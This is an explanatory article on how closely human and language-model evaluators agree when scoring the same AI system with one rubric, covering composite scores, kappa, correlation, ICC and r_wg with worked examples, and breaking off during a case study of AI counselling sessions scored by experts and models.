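# Agreement between human and language-model evaluators scoring the same AI system with one rubric

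## Scoring one AI system with a shared rubric

Rubric scoring is a way to judge an AI system's work when no answer key can settle whether the work is good. Someone writes a rubric that lists the qualities good work should have and explains what each mark on the scale means. Several evaluators then use it to mark the system's outputs, such as replies to customers or summaries of articles. An evaluator can be a person or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now give much of their scoring to language models, and whether they can rely on the results depends largely on how closely the models' marks match those people would give using the same rubric.

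### From criteria to a composite score

A rubric is a list of criteria, each describing one quality that evaluators score separately. The invented rubric below would suit an assistant that answers tenants' questions about their leases. Marks of 2 and 4 fall between the descriptions.

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Wrong on the main point | Right on the main point, wrong on a detail | No errors |
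| Completeness | Question left unanswered | Answer lacks a step the tenant must take | Every step present |
| Clarity | A tenant could not follow it | Needs a second reading | Clear at first reading |
| Caution | No mention of a serious risk | Vague mention of the risk | Clear warning, with advice on when to see a lawyer |

Suppose a tenant asks how to end a lease early, and two evaluators, Anna and Ben, score the assistant's reply. In the order of the table, Anna gives 4, 3, 5 and 2, and Ben gives 3, 4, 3 and 4. The plain average comes out the same for both:

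$$\text{Anna: } \frac{4+3+5+2}{4} = 3.5 \qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{3+4+3+4}{4} = 3.5$$

This number is a composite score, computed from the criterion scores by a fixed rule. Anna and Ben have identical composites although they disagree on all four criteria, by two points on both clarity and caution. The composite also depends on the rule. If the developer gives correctness 40 per cent of the weight, caution 30, completeness 20 and clarity 10, Anna's composite drops to 3.3 while Ben's stays at 3.5. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes weighted scoring and a stricter rule under which the output must pass every check. With a pass mark of 3 on each criterion, Ben would pass the reply and Anna would fail it on caution.

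An overall score is the evaluator's direct judgement of the whole reply. Anna might give this reply a 2 overall, because a tenant who acts on it without knowing the risk could lose a deposit. This does not contradict her composite score of 3.5, because the developer decided how much caution counts in the composite, while Anna decided for herself in the overall score, using weights nobody else can see. A difference between one evaluator's composite and another's overall score can therefore come from the scoring method as well as from a difference of opinion.

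Evaluators share a rubric only if they all receive the same criteria and scale, and researchers often don't ensure this. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examined how studies scored fluency in SummEval, a widely used set of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while viewing five summaries side by side. Later researchers who tested language models against those ratings used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and some changed the definition of fluency or gave none. Differences between the model and human scores may therefore come partly from the instructions.

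*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a project that turns exams into tests for AI models, shows how much the rubric affects scoring. With the rubric, small, cheap judges gave answers the same scores as the most expensive judges did. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less. But exams come with official answers, which were nearly all that mattered in the rubric, so the result may not extend to criteria like clarity or caution.

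### The language model as an evaluator

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) together with its prompt (the text it receives) and its settings, so the model's name alone does not identify the judge. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running such judges, treats these as separate design choices: the underlying model, the prompt template, the output format and scoring scheme, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and whether the model explains itself before it scores. The configurations in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also include the parser that turns the model's text into a verdict and a limit on the length of that text. One judge there could write up to 512 tokens (word fragments), while another was limited to 8, enough for a verdict and little else.

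Some set-ups combine several judges. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case independently, and GPT-6 Astra decides any case where their labels differ. Both human and language-model evaluators also have a context, which is everything they see besides the rubric and the output, such as a reference answer or the name of the system that produced the output.

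Much of the appeal of language-model evaluators is their low price. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language models cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 scored pairs on a mix of student work and AI output, where a pair is one output and one criterion. At those rates, scoring 250 replies on the lease rubric's four criteria would cost a few dollars at most. Experts cost far more. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing rubrics, at about 17.7 minutes and $29.50 per accepted rubric. Because they were writing rubrics rather than applying them, this gives only a rough idea of what their scoring would cost.

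LLM judges can also score far more outputs than people can. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges in five weeks. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 9,000 hours. Anthropic lists flexibility and scale among the strengths of model-based graders, but notes that their results vary from run to run and that they need calibration against human graders. Chehbouni and colleagues are more critical, arguing that researchers adopted LLM judges before anyone had properly examined whether they work.

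### Four questions about a set of scores

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then used the same protocol to score whether each of four legal steps occurred, how comprehensive each step was, and how concise the whole analysis was. The students and the LLM judges agreed on the order of the three prompts (rank agreement) but not on the marks themselves (absolute agreement). For the best prompt, the students' average mark for comprehensiveness was 4.45 and the LLM judges' was 4.13, so the students were more lenient here.

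Whether that counts as good agreement depends on what one wants to know. People who ask if an LLM judge is "reliable" may mean any of four things: whether the judge gives the same output the same score each time, whether different LLM judges agree with each other, whether they agree with people, or whether the scores measure the quality that the rubric's author had in mind.

Run-to-run reliability is the easiest kind to check, since it takes only a second run. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3 per cent. But a repeatable judge can still be useless. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable. Two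 of their 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a milder form of this problem, as they were highly repeatable but markedly favoured one position.

Agreement between model judges can be misleading in a similar way, because models may share scoring tendencies. On comprehensiveness, Raina and colleagues found an agreement coefficient of 0.41 among the three judges and 0.09 among the three students, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. But each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern common to models and cannot substitute for people.

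That conclusion is somewhat too strong for the data. The students gave mostly 4s and 5s and were within a point of each other 87 per cent of the time. When nearly all scores are at the top of the scale, a coefficient that corrects for chance stays low, and there is hardly any human ranking for a judge to match. The study shows that three models can agree with each other without agreeing with a particular panel, but it is weaker evidence that the models were wrong about the legal analyses.

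Agreement with people cannot establish that scores are valid, meaning that they measure the intended quality, because people can share a mistake. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on the social sciences to distinguish random error, which makes a measurement unreliable, from systematic error, which makes it invalid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly by having LLM judges assess whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. They made small edits to the claims. Some changed only the wording or format and should have left the verdict the same, while others changed the claim's scope or how firmly it committed (by dropping a "may", for example) and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators determined the direction in which each of these latter edits shifted the claim. Seven LLM judges kept their verdict on 94.5 per cent of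 the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered, so they would have scored very well on a test of consistency alone.

### Why an agreement figure needs a human baseline

How well a judge agrees with human experts is easier to interpret when compared with how well the experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks with expert-written rubrics, two experts and several models marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met. Corrected for chance, and on a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the two experts was 0.589. The judges o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.603 and 0.605. Tiwari's judges did much worse than the human baseline. Their scores correlated at 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, while pairs of those raters correlated at 0.967 on average.

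Much of the field's caution on this point comes from *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. Agreement varied widely with the property being judged. The models agreed well with human raters on instruction following and steps of mathematical reasoning, but poorly on safety and toxicity, where agreement sometimes fell below chance. They also matched human ratings less well on machine-written text, which is what evaluators of AI systems often have to score, than on text written by people. The models are now old, but the human baselines are still useful for interpreting correlations. GPT-4o correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on one set of news summaries and 0.63 on a set of English-to-German translations. The translation result is weaker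 despite the higher correlation, because individual raters reached 0.62 against the pooled ratings on the summaries and 0.81 on the translations.

Bavaresco and colleagues also found that models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Narayanan (2026) later found the opposite in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, which compared one judge's scores for SummEval's 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's scores correlated with the rest of the crowd panel's at about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. JUDGE-BENCH compared experts and non-experts across different datasets, so task differences may explain its result, whereas Narayanan's panels rated the same summaries. However, Narayanan's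 result comes from one dataset, and its experts saw each other's scores before their second round of rating. These results suggest that agreement with humans is hard to interpret without knowing which humans gave the scores.

People must also be tested on the same task as the judge. Researchers usually compare a judge with the average or median of several raters, which is steadier than any one person's marks. If they then compare people only with one another individually, the judge has an easier target. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, therefore held out one rater at a time and compared that person with the median of the rest. Their software engineering material included commit messages (short notes that describe a change to code) and program code that people had written, so it serves only as a comparison for the scoring of AI output. On all three benchmarks,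 the best judges from the original studies performed worse overall than the held-out human, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

### Scoring agents for signs of consciousness

Many scores circulate without a baseline. In 2026 a developer of experimental AI agents posted on a forum an attempt to score agent designs on consciousness indicators, which are mechanisms that one theory or another links to consciousness. The agents are programs that call a language model in a loop and feed its output back to it. Schäffer, in *indicators vs structural signals*, calls the indicator approach a "theory-heavy" rubric, and the exercise has the familiar parts: criteria, a scale, evaluators and a composite. The developer took one stripped-down agent and varied only the component that detects when the agent's thinking is stuck in a loop. One version lacked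 the component, another used a simple word matcher, and another used a second language model to monitor the agent.

The developer scored these versions, and then a range of fuller designs, on two rubrics. The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, combines the probabilities implied by thirteen theoretical stances. A bare language model scored 0.08 on it, a typical 2026 agent 0.29 and a human 0.85. The other, SAS-1, is the developer's own weighted checklist of fourteen signals. GPT-5.2 co-wrote the research paper on those signals, according to the framework's website, Structural Alignment.

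The developer says the marks came from evaluation "by me and by machines", but the post gives no figure for how closely the developer and the machines agreed. Both rubrics put the designs in broadly the same order, and the developer advises readers to trust that order over the absolute values. However, the same evaluators used both rubrics, so the similar order doesn't test whether different evaluators would agree using one rubric. If the developer and the models share a generous idea of what counts as a system that models itself, for example, the same designs will score well under both rubrics. The developer also corrected two of the thirteen stances and found that the recalculated scores barely moved, but this checks the arithmetic from marks to probability, not the marks themselves. Testing whether the jump from 0.08 to 0.29 would hold with a different evaluator would require the separate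 marks of the developer and of each model, and preferably those of a few people who had no part in building the agents.

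## How agreement between evaluators is measured

The measured level of agreement depends heavily on the statistic used to compare the evaluators' separate marks. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, computed 20 coefficients for four data sets and got very different values from the same data.

Suppose Anna scores three AI systems 2, 3 and 4, and Ben scores them 3, 4 and 5. They agree about which system is best and by how much, but they never give a system the same score. If the developer only wants to pick the best system, the difference doesn't matter. If the developer plans to release every system that scores at least 4, it would release one using Anna's scores and two using Ben's.

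### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two evaluators give the same mark. For Anna and Ben it is zero. The figure is easy to understand, but it can be high for the wrong reason: two evaluators who pass nearly everything will usually agree even if neither reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Cohen introduced it in 1960, and his first example, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, had two psychologists sorting people into three diagnostic categories. The formula is

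$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of items on which the evaluators agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual mix of marks but handed them out at random.

Suppose two evaluators pass or fail 100 replies on caution. Both pass 40, both fail 40, and they disagree on the other 20, with each failing 10 that the other passes. Percent agreement is 80%. Each passes half the replies, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose the assistant is better, so both evaluators pass 80 replies and disagree on the other 20 as before. Percent agreement is still 80%, but each evaluator now passes 90 replies, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11.

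The low kappa for the better assistant gives no evidence that the evaluators can spot the same bad replies, but it is also low because there are few bad replies to spot. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* provides an extreme example, though only as a comparison, because the material scored was written by people. Eight people applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0.027. On five others they all gave identical marks, and kappa could not be computed. Safety evaluation of AI systems often produces such lopsided marks, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the raw percentage beside the chance-corrected figures.

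On a scale of 1 to 5, plain kappa has another weakness, because a 4 against a 5 counts as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classes its use on ordered scales as an error. Weighted kappa gives each pair of marks $i$ and $j$ a penalty $w_{ij}$ that grows with the distance between them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is how often the pair occurs and $e_{ij}$ is how often it would occur by chance. Anna and Ben are always one point apart, so if the penalty is the squared distance, their average penalty is 1. Pairing their marks at random would give an average of 21/9, or 2.33, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/2.33 = 0.57. If the penalty is the plain distance, the chance average is 11/9 and weighted kappa is 0.18. Plain kappa for the same marks is −0.29. A published weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless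 the study also states the weights.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of evaluators. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to check LLM judges, defines it as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. When disagreement is measured as the squared distance between scores, Anna and Ben have an alpha of 0.55.

Averaging any of these coefficients over criteria or judges can hide large differences between them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges' ratings of chatbot responses to users who showed signs of psychosis with a human consensus. The average kappa was 0.66, but values for individual criteria and judges ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

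### Correlation

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Anna's scores differ from her average by −1, 0 and 1, and Ben's differ from his by the same amounts, so the correlation is 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. It would still be 1 if Ben added two points to every score, or if he squeezed his scores proportionally into the middle of the scale.

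Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures rank agreement alone. When there are no ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. If Ben had scored the systems 3, 5 and 4, two of them would have swapped places, and the correlation would be 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. Kendall's tau, another rank measure, compares the items in pairs. Two of the three pairs would be in the same order for both evaluators and one in the opposite order, which gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Pearson's correlation also reflects spacing: scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 5 have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of 0.96.

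A high correlation with human scores does not show that an LLM judge's scores can replace them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, adds two checks. One is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between judge and human scores, which is larger when a judge is always too strict. The other is kappa for the pass/fail decision, since a judge can follow human scores closely over the whole scale and still disagree with people about whether work near the pass mark should pass.

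Comparing the two types of statistic can also show how evaluators disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured agreement among its LLM judges with both alpha and Spearman's correlation, on 200 outputs per metric. Alpha for factual correctness was 0.68 on question answering and 0.55 on summaries, and the rank correlations were nearly identical. They would have been much higher than the alphas if the judges had differed mainly in leniency. The judges therefore disagreed about which outputs were better, and adjusting each judge's average would not have helped much.

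### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in scores into parts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as an overall average plus three terms: how far the item is above or below average, how lenient the evaluator is, and whatever remains. If $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ are the variances of these terms, the ICC for absolute agreement is

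$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

In practice researchers estimate it from mean squares, which measure the variation between systems ($MS_S$), between evaluators ($MS_R$) and in the remainder ($MS_E$), for $n$ systems and $k$ evaluators:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{MS_S-MS_E}{MS_S+(k-1)MS_E+\frac{k}{n}(MS_R-MS_E)}$$

The three systems' average scores are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their squared distances from the overall average of 3.5 add up to 2. Multiplying by the two evaluators and dividing by $n-1=2$ gives $MS_S = 2$. The evaluators' averages are 3 and 4, with squared distances that add up to 0.5. Multiplying by the three systems and dividing by $k-1=1$ gives $MS_R = 1.5$. Nothing is left over, so $MS_E = 0$, and

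$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{2}{2+\frac{2}{3}\times 1.5} = 0.67$$

ICC(2,k) describes the average of all $k$ evaluators instead of a single one:

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{MS_S-MS_E}{MS_S+\frac{1}{n}(MS_R-MS_E)} = \frac{2}{2+0.5} = 0.80$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of a panel's average score rises quickly as evaluators are added. If a single evaluator has an ICC of 0.40, the average of twelve has an ICC of 0.89, provided that their errors are independent, which is doubtful for language models with shared biases. A reader who sees only the ICC of the average could easily overestimate how reliable any one evaluator is.

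The consistency ICC leaves leniency out of the formula and is 1 for Anna and Ben. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when evaluators differ systematically, because the gap between them shows the effect of leniency.

| Statistic | Anna and Ben | Does Ben's extra point lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | Yes |
| Kappa, plain | −0.29 | Yes |
| Kappa, squared weights | 0.57 | Yes |
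| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.55 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | No |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | No |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | No |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.67 | Yes |
| ICC(2,k), absolute agreement | 0.80 | Yes |

The name ICC(2,1) comes from Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass correlations* (1979), but many later authors write ICC(A,1) for the same quantity, with A for absolute agreement. *DV-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on data visualisation, says it uses ICC(A,1) to compare human and LLM scores but prints the consistency formula, which gives 1 instead of 0.67 for Anna and Ben. Software may still have computed the right version, but a reader cannot tell from the formula.

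Measured agreement also depends on whether the calculation uses individual scores or averages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve people and six language models score the same 150 items. They averaged each group's scores for each item, then computed ICC(A,1) between the two sets of averages. A typical person and a typical model would probably agree less than these averages did. Each group was highly reliable on its own, but agreement between the groups was lower and changed with the length of the scale.

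Any ICC also depends on how much the systems differ. If the three systems were closer in quality, Anna might give them 3, 3.5 and 4, and Ben might give them 4, 4.5 and 5. Ben would still score each system one point higher, but ICC(2,1) would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

### Limits of agreement

Sometimes the most useful answer is simply how many points apart two evaluators are likely to be. Bland-Altman limits of agreement give the average difference $\bar d$ between two sets of scores and the band in which about 95 per cent of differences should fall, if they roughly follow a bell curve:

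$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,s_d$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose an LLM judge's composites for five replies differ from a person's by 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The average difference is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.57, so the limits run from −0.82 to 1.42. The judge is slightly lenient on average, but on a single reply it could be well over a point too high.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Abstract Evaluation Tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) applied this method to scores for 160 conference abstracts. Fourteen reviewers and three language models used one rubric of seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Researchers wrote the abstracts, so the study is only a point of comparison for the scoring of AI output. Claude Sonnet 4.5's composites differed from the human averages by −0.02 on average, with limits of −1.13 and 1.08. Gemini 3 Pro's composites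 were 0.42 points higher than the human averages on average, with limits of −0.94 and 1.78. Claude therefore closely matched the human mean across all 160 abstracts, but its score for a single abstract could differ from the human average by about a point. That difference could change whether a borderline abstract is accepted.

Labels such as "good" and "excellent" deserve little weight because they depend on the cut-offs used to interpret an ICC. In the same study, agreement among the three models on the composite was 0.80, which Liu and colleagues call excellent but which is only good under the cut-offs that *Scoring reading parameters* takes from Koo and Li. Gemini's agreement with people was 0.38, which is fair on Liu and colleagues' scale and poor on Koo and Li's. Liu and colleagues used a one-way ICC for the comparisons with people because different pairs of reviewers had read each abstract.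 Liljequist and colleagues show that this version misleads when evaluators differ systematically in leniency, as Gemini did, so the differences in points are easier to interpret.

### When there is only one system

Developers often want a score for a single system, but correlation and ICC across systems require more than one. If Anna gives the system 3 and Ben gives it 4, each score equals its evaluator's average, so the correlation formula becomes zero divided by zero. The ICC cannot be computed either, because it depends on variation between systems.

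Some simple measures of agreement describe the spread of scores directly. Suppose five evaluators score a system 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. The range is 2 points, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the average distance from the mean is 0.4. In *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, O'Neill (2017) recommends considering the average distance because it is easy to interpret. One suggested upper limit for this distance is $A/6$ on a scale with $A$ points, or 0.83 on a five-point scale.

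James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, a report that became a journal article in 1984, proposed an index for exactly this situation. Their examples include reviewers who judge one manuscript and assessors who rate one manager. The index compares the variance of the actual scores, $s^2$, with the variance that random answers would have. If every point on an $A$-point scale is equally likely, that variance is $(A^2-1)/12$, so

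$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(A^2-1)/12}$$

The five scores average 4. Their squared distances from 4 add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of evaluators gives $s^2 = 0.5$. Random answers on a five-point scale have a variance of 24/12 = 2, so $r_{wg}$ = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A value of 1 means everyone gave the same score, and 0 means the scores are as scattered as random ones. The value can be negative when evaluators split into opposing camps. James and colleagues advised resetting negative values to 0, but O'Neill objects that this discards useful information, since a panel divided between 1s and 5s is very different from one that answers at random.

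### What would random answers look like?

The main objection to $r_{wg}$ is that evaluators without any real agreement would hardly spread their marks evenly over the scale. If they all tend to be generous, they will cluster at 4 and 5 whatever the quality of the system, and the index will count this shared leniency as agreement. Language models that share scoring habits are an obvious case. James and colleagues knew of the problem and worked out the variance for several other patterns on a five-point scale. Applied to the scores 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, they give these results:

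| Assumed pattern without real agreement | Variance | $r_{wg}$ |
|---|---|---|
| All marks equally likely | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Slight leniency | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| Preference for the middle | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Moderate leniency | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Strong leniency | 0.44 | −0.14 |

The usual response is to report a range. James and colleagues advise researchers to choose a few plausible patterns and report the lowest and highest resulting values. For a panel that might be unbiased or moderately lenient, the range here would be 0.44 to 0.75. James and colleagues add that the choice of patterns should rest on evidence other than the scores, because scores around 4 may come from generous evaluators or from a good system. They suggest, for example, checking how raters answer ambiguous questions or response scales with no question attached. A developer can easily run a similar test on an LLM judge by giving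 it deliberately bad replies and checking whether it still scores them 4.

Researchers seldom follow this advice. In *Selecting Null Distributions When Calculating rwg*, Meyer, Mumford and colleagues (2014) examined 440 uses of the index in organisational research, where people mostly rate colleagues, managers and teams. In about 76 per cent of the calculations, researchers did not state the random pattern they used. Meyer and colleagues then recalculated the values for which they saw a reason to expect bias. Of those that had passed the customary threshold of 0.70, 34 per cent fell below it when they assumed slight leniency, and 80 per cent when they assumed strong leniency. O'Neill traces the threshold itself to little more than a phone call. Meyer and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, because the person who hopes to show agreement usually picks the pattern.

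Reporting only the standard deviation would avoid the problem, since it needs no assumption about random answers, but it gives readers no reference point and also shrinks when everyone is lenient. Another index, $a_{wg}$, uses the largest variance possible at the panel's average, and is 0.73 for these five scores. For a small panel, it is probably best to publish the scores themselves, with the standard deviation and a range for $r_{wg}$.

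### Agreement across outputs and criteria

A single system usually produces many outputs that evaluators can score separately, so correlation and ICC can still be computed across outputs instead of systems. They then measure agreement on individual outputs, which can differ from agreement on the system's average score. Suppose Anna scores four replies 2, 4, 2 and 4, and Ben scores them 4, 2, 4 and 2. Both give the system an average of 3, yet the correlation across replies is −1. Two evaluators can also rank the replies identically while one gives the system a much higher average. *DV-World* therefore measures agreement on single rubric items, on the total for each task, and on the ranking of the agents.

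Agreement across criteria measures whether evaluators see the same strengths and weaknesses. On the four criteria, Anna gave the lease assistant's reply marks of 4, 3, 5 and 2, and Ben gave it 3, 4, 3 and 4. Their marks have a correlation of −0.89, which means that Ben tended to see weaknesses where Anna saw strengths.

The ICC across criteria can also be low when evaluators largely agree. James and colleagues made up an example in which ten judges rate one target on six items and give only 4s and 5s. Each item has an $r_{wg}$ of about 0.86. The judges' marks match exactly only 45 per cent of the time, and the ICC across items is near zero because the average mark hardly varies from item to item. An AI system that does equally well on every criterion would produce a low ICC for the same reason.

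### What a composite hides

Suppose two evaluators score one system 5, 1, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 3, 3 on the four criteria of the lease rubric. Both composites are 3, so their range and standard deviation are zero. But one evaluator thinks that the system is always correct and leaves the question unanswered, while the other thinks the opposite. The difference between two composites is

$$C_A - C_B = \sum_c w_c\,(a_c - b_c)$$

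where $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the two evaluators' marks on it. With equal weights, a difference of +4 on correctness and −4 on completeness cancel out. With the lease developer's unequal weights, which give correctness 40 per cent and completeness only 20, the composites become 3.4 and 2.6.

With a larger panel, the spread of composites depends on whether evaluators who are generous on one criterion are also generous on the others. Suppose marks on each criterion have a standard deviation of 1 point across evaluators. If disagreements on different criteria are unrelated, the composite has a standard deviation of 0.50 with equal weights and 0.55 with the unequal weights. If evaluators differ only in how lenient they are overall, the standard deviation is 1.00 whatever the weights. A narrow spread of composites can therefore occur when evaluators agree,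 or when they disagree on many criteria in unrelated ways.

Applying $r_{wg}$ to composite scores can overstate agreement. Suppose that evaluators mark all four criteria at random. Each mark has a variance of 2, but the average of four unrelated marks has a variance of only 0.5. Dividing by 2, as for a single score, gives an $r_{wg}$ of $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$. James and colleagues have a separate formula for several items, but it assumes that all the items measure the same quality, which correctness and clarity do not. O'Neill also notes that the formula's values rise as items are added, even when the disagreement on each item stays the same.

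Liu and colleagues' study of abstracts shows such masking in real scores, though again for text written by people. Gemini's composite score had an ICC of 0.38 with the human reviewers, but the ICC was 0.00 on two of the seven criteria that make up the composite, impact and applicability.

Some rubrics also cap the total when a reply fails one criterion, so that good style cannot make up for a dangerous omission. This cap can magnify disagreement between evaluators. Suppose that a score of 1 on any criterion limits the composite to 2, and that five evaluators give a reply 5 on everything except caution, where three give it a 2 and two give it a 1. Without the cap, the composites are 4.25 and 4.00, with a standard deviation of 0.14. With the cap, they are 4.25 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.23.

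The cap can also hide disagreement. If one evaluator gives marks of 5, 5, 5 and 1 and another gives 3, 3, 2 and 1, their averages are 4.00 and 2.25, but the cap reduces both totals to 2. When a rubric has such a cap, kappa for whether each evaluator applied it is more informative about the panel than the standard deviation of the totals.

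## Fifteen counselling experts and four language models scoring the same sessions

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Counseling in Japanese*, had people and language models score the same AI counselling sessions using one rubric. A revision in August 2026 replaced the first version's older models with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but kept the sessions and the panel of experts. All the evaluators scored four criteria and gave a direct overall score, so it is possible to check whether a composite of the four criteria would lead a developer to choose the same system as the overall score.

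### Eighteen sessions with simulated clients

Language models wrote both sides of the conversations. Claude 3 Opus played six clients, a woman and a man in each of three age groups (twenties, forties and sixties). All six wanted to talk about problems at work. Each client had one session with each of three AI counsellors, for 18 sessions in total. Each session ran for ten exchanges after the client's opening message.

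The first counsellor, GPT-minimal, was GPT-4 Turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging. The second, GPT-SMDP, was the same model with a much longer "Structured Multi-step Dialogue Prompt", which told it to reflect the client's words back twice before asking a question and to keep advice to a minimum. The prompt also set the order of topics: the current problem, the situation the client would like, what the client had tried, what help was available, and a first step. The third counsellor, Claude-SMDP, was Claude 3 Opus with the same long prompt.

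The sessions with one client, a man in his twenties who was unhappy with his supervisor, show the difference. GPT-minimal expressed sympathy, suggested that he talk to colleagues or the personnel department, and then spent most of the session encouraging him. GPT-SMDP mostly restated what he had said and asked the next question, until he decided to email the personnel department that afternoon.

The fifteen experts included clinical psychologists, doctors, nurses and career counsellors. Experts with at least ten years of counselling experience supplied 70 per cent of the sets of ratings. Each expert received a client's three sessions together and was not told which counsellor had conducted which session. Some experts scored all six clients' sessions and others scored only one client's, so each session had 8 to 10 ratings. Each model scored every session three times on each criterion and overall,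 giving 270 scores per model.

### What the criteria mean

The four criteria come from the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), which is used to judge how well a clinician practises motivational interviewing. In this style of counselling, clients work out their own reasons to change instead of being told to. The manual describes each mark from 1 to 5, and Kiuchi and colleagues also let both the experts and the models give half points.

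| Criterion | What a good counsellor does |
|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | Draws out what the client says in favour of changing, and builds on it |
| Softening sustain talk | Avoids dwelling on the client's reasons for leaving things as they are |
| Partnership | Treats the client as an equal whose ideas shape the session |
| Empathy | Understands the client's point of view, including things the client has not yet said |

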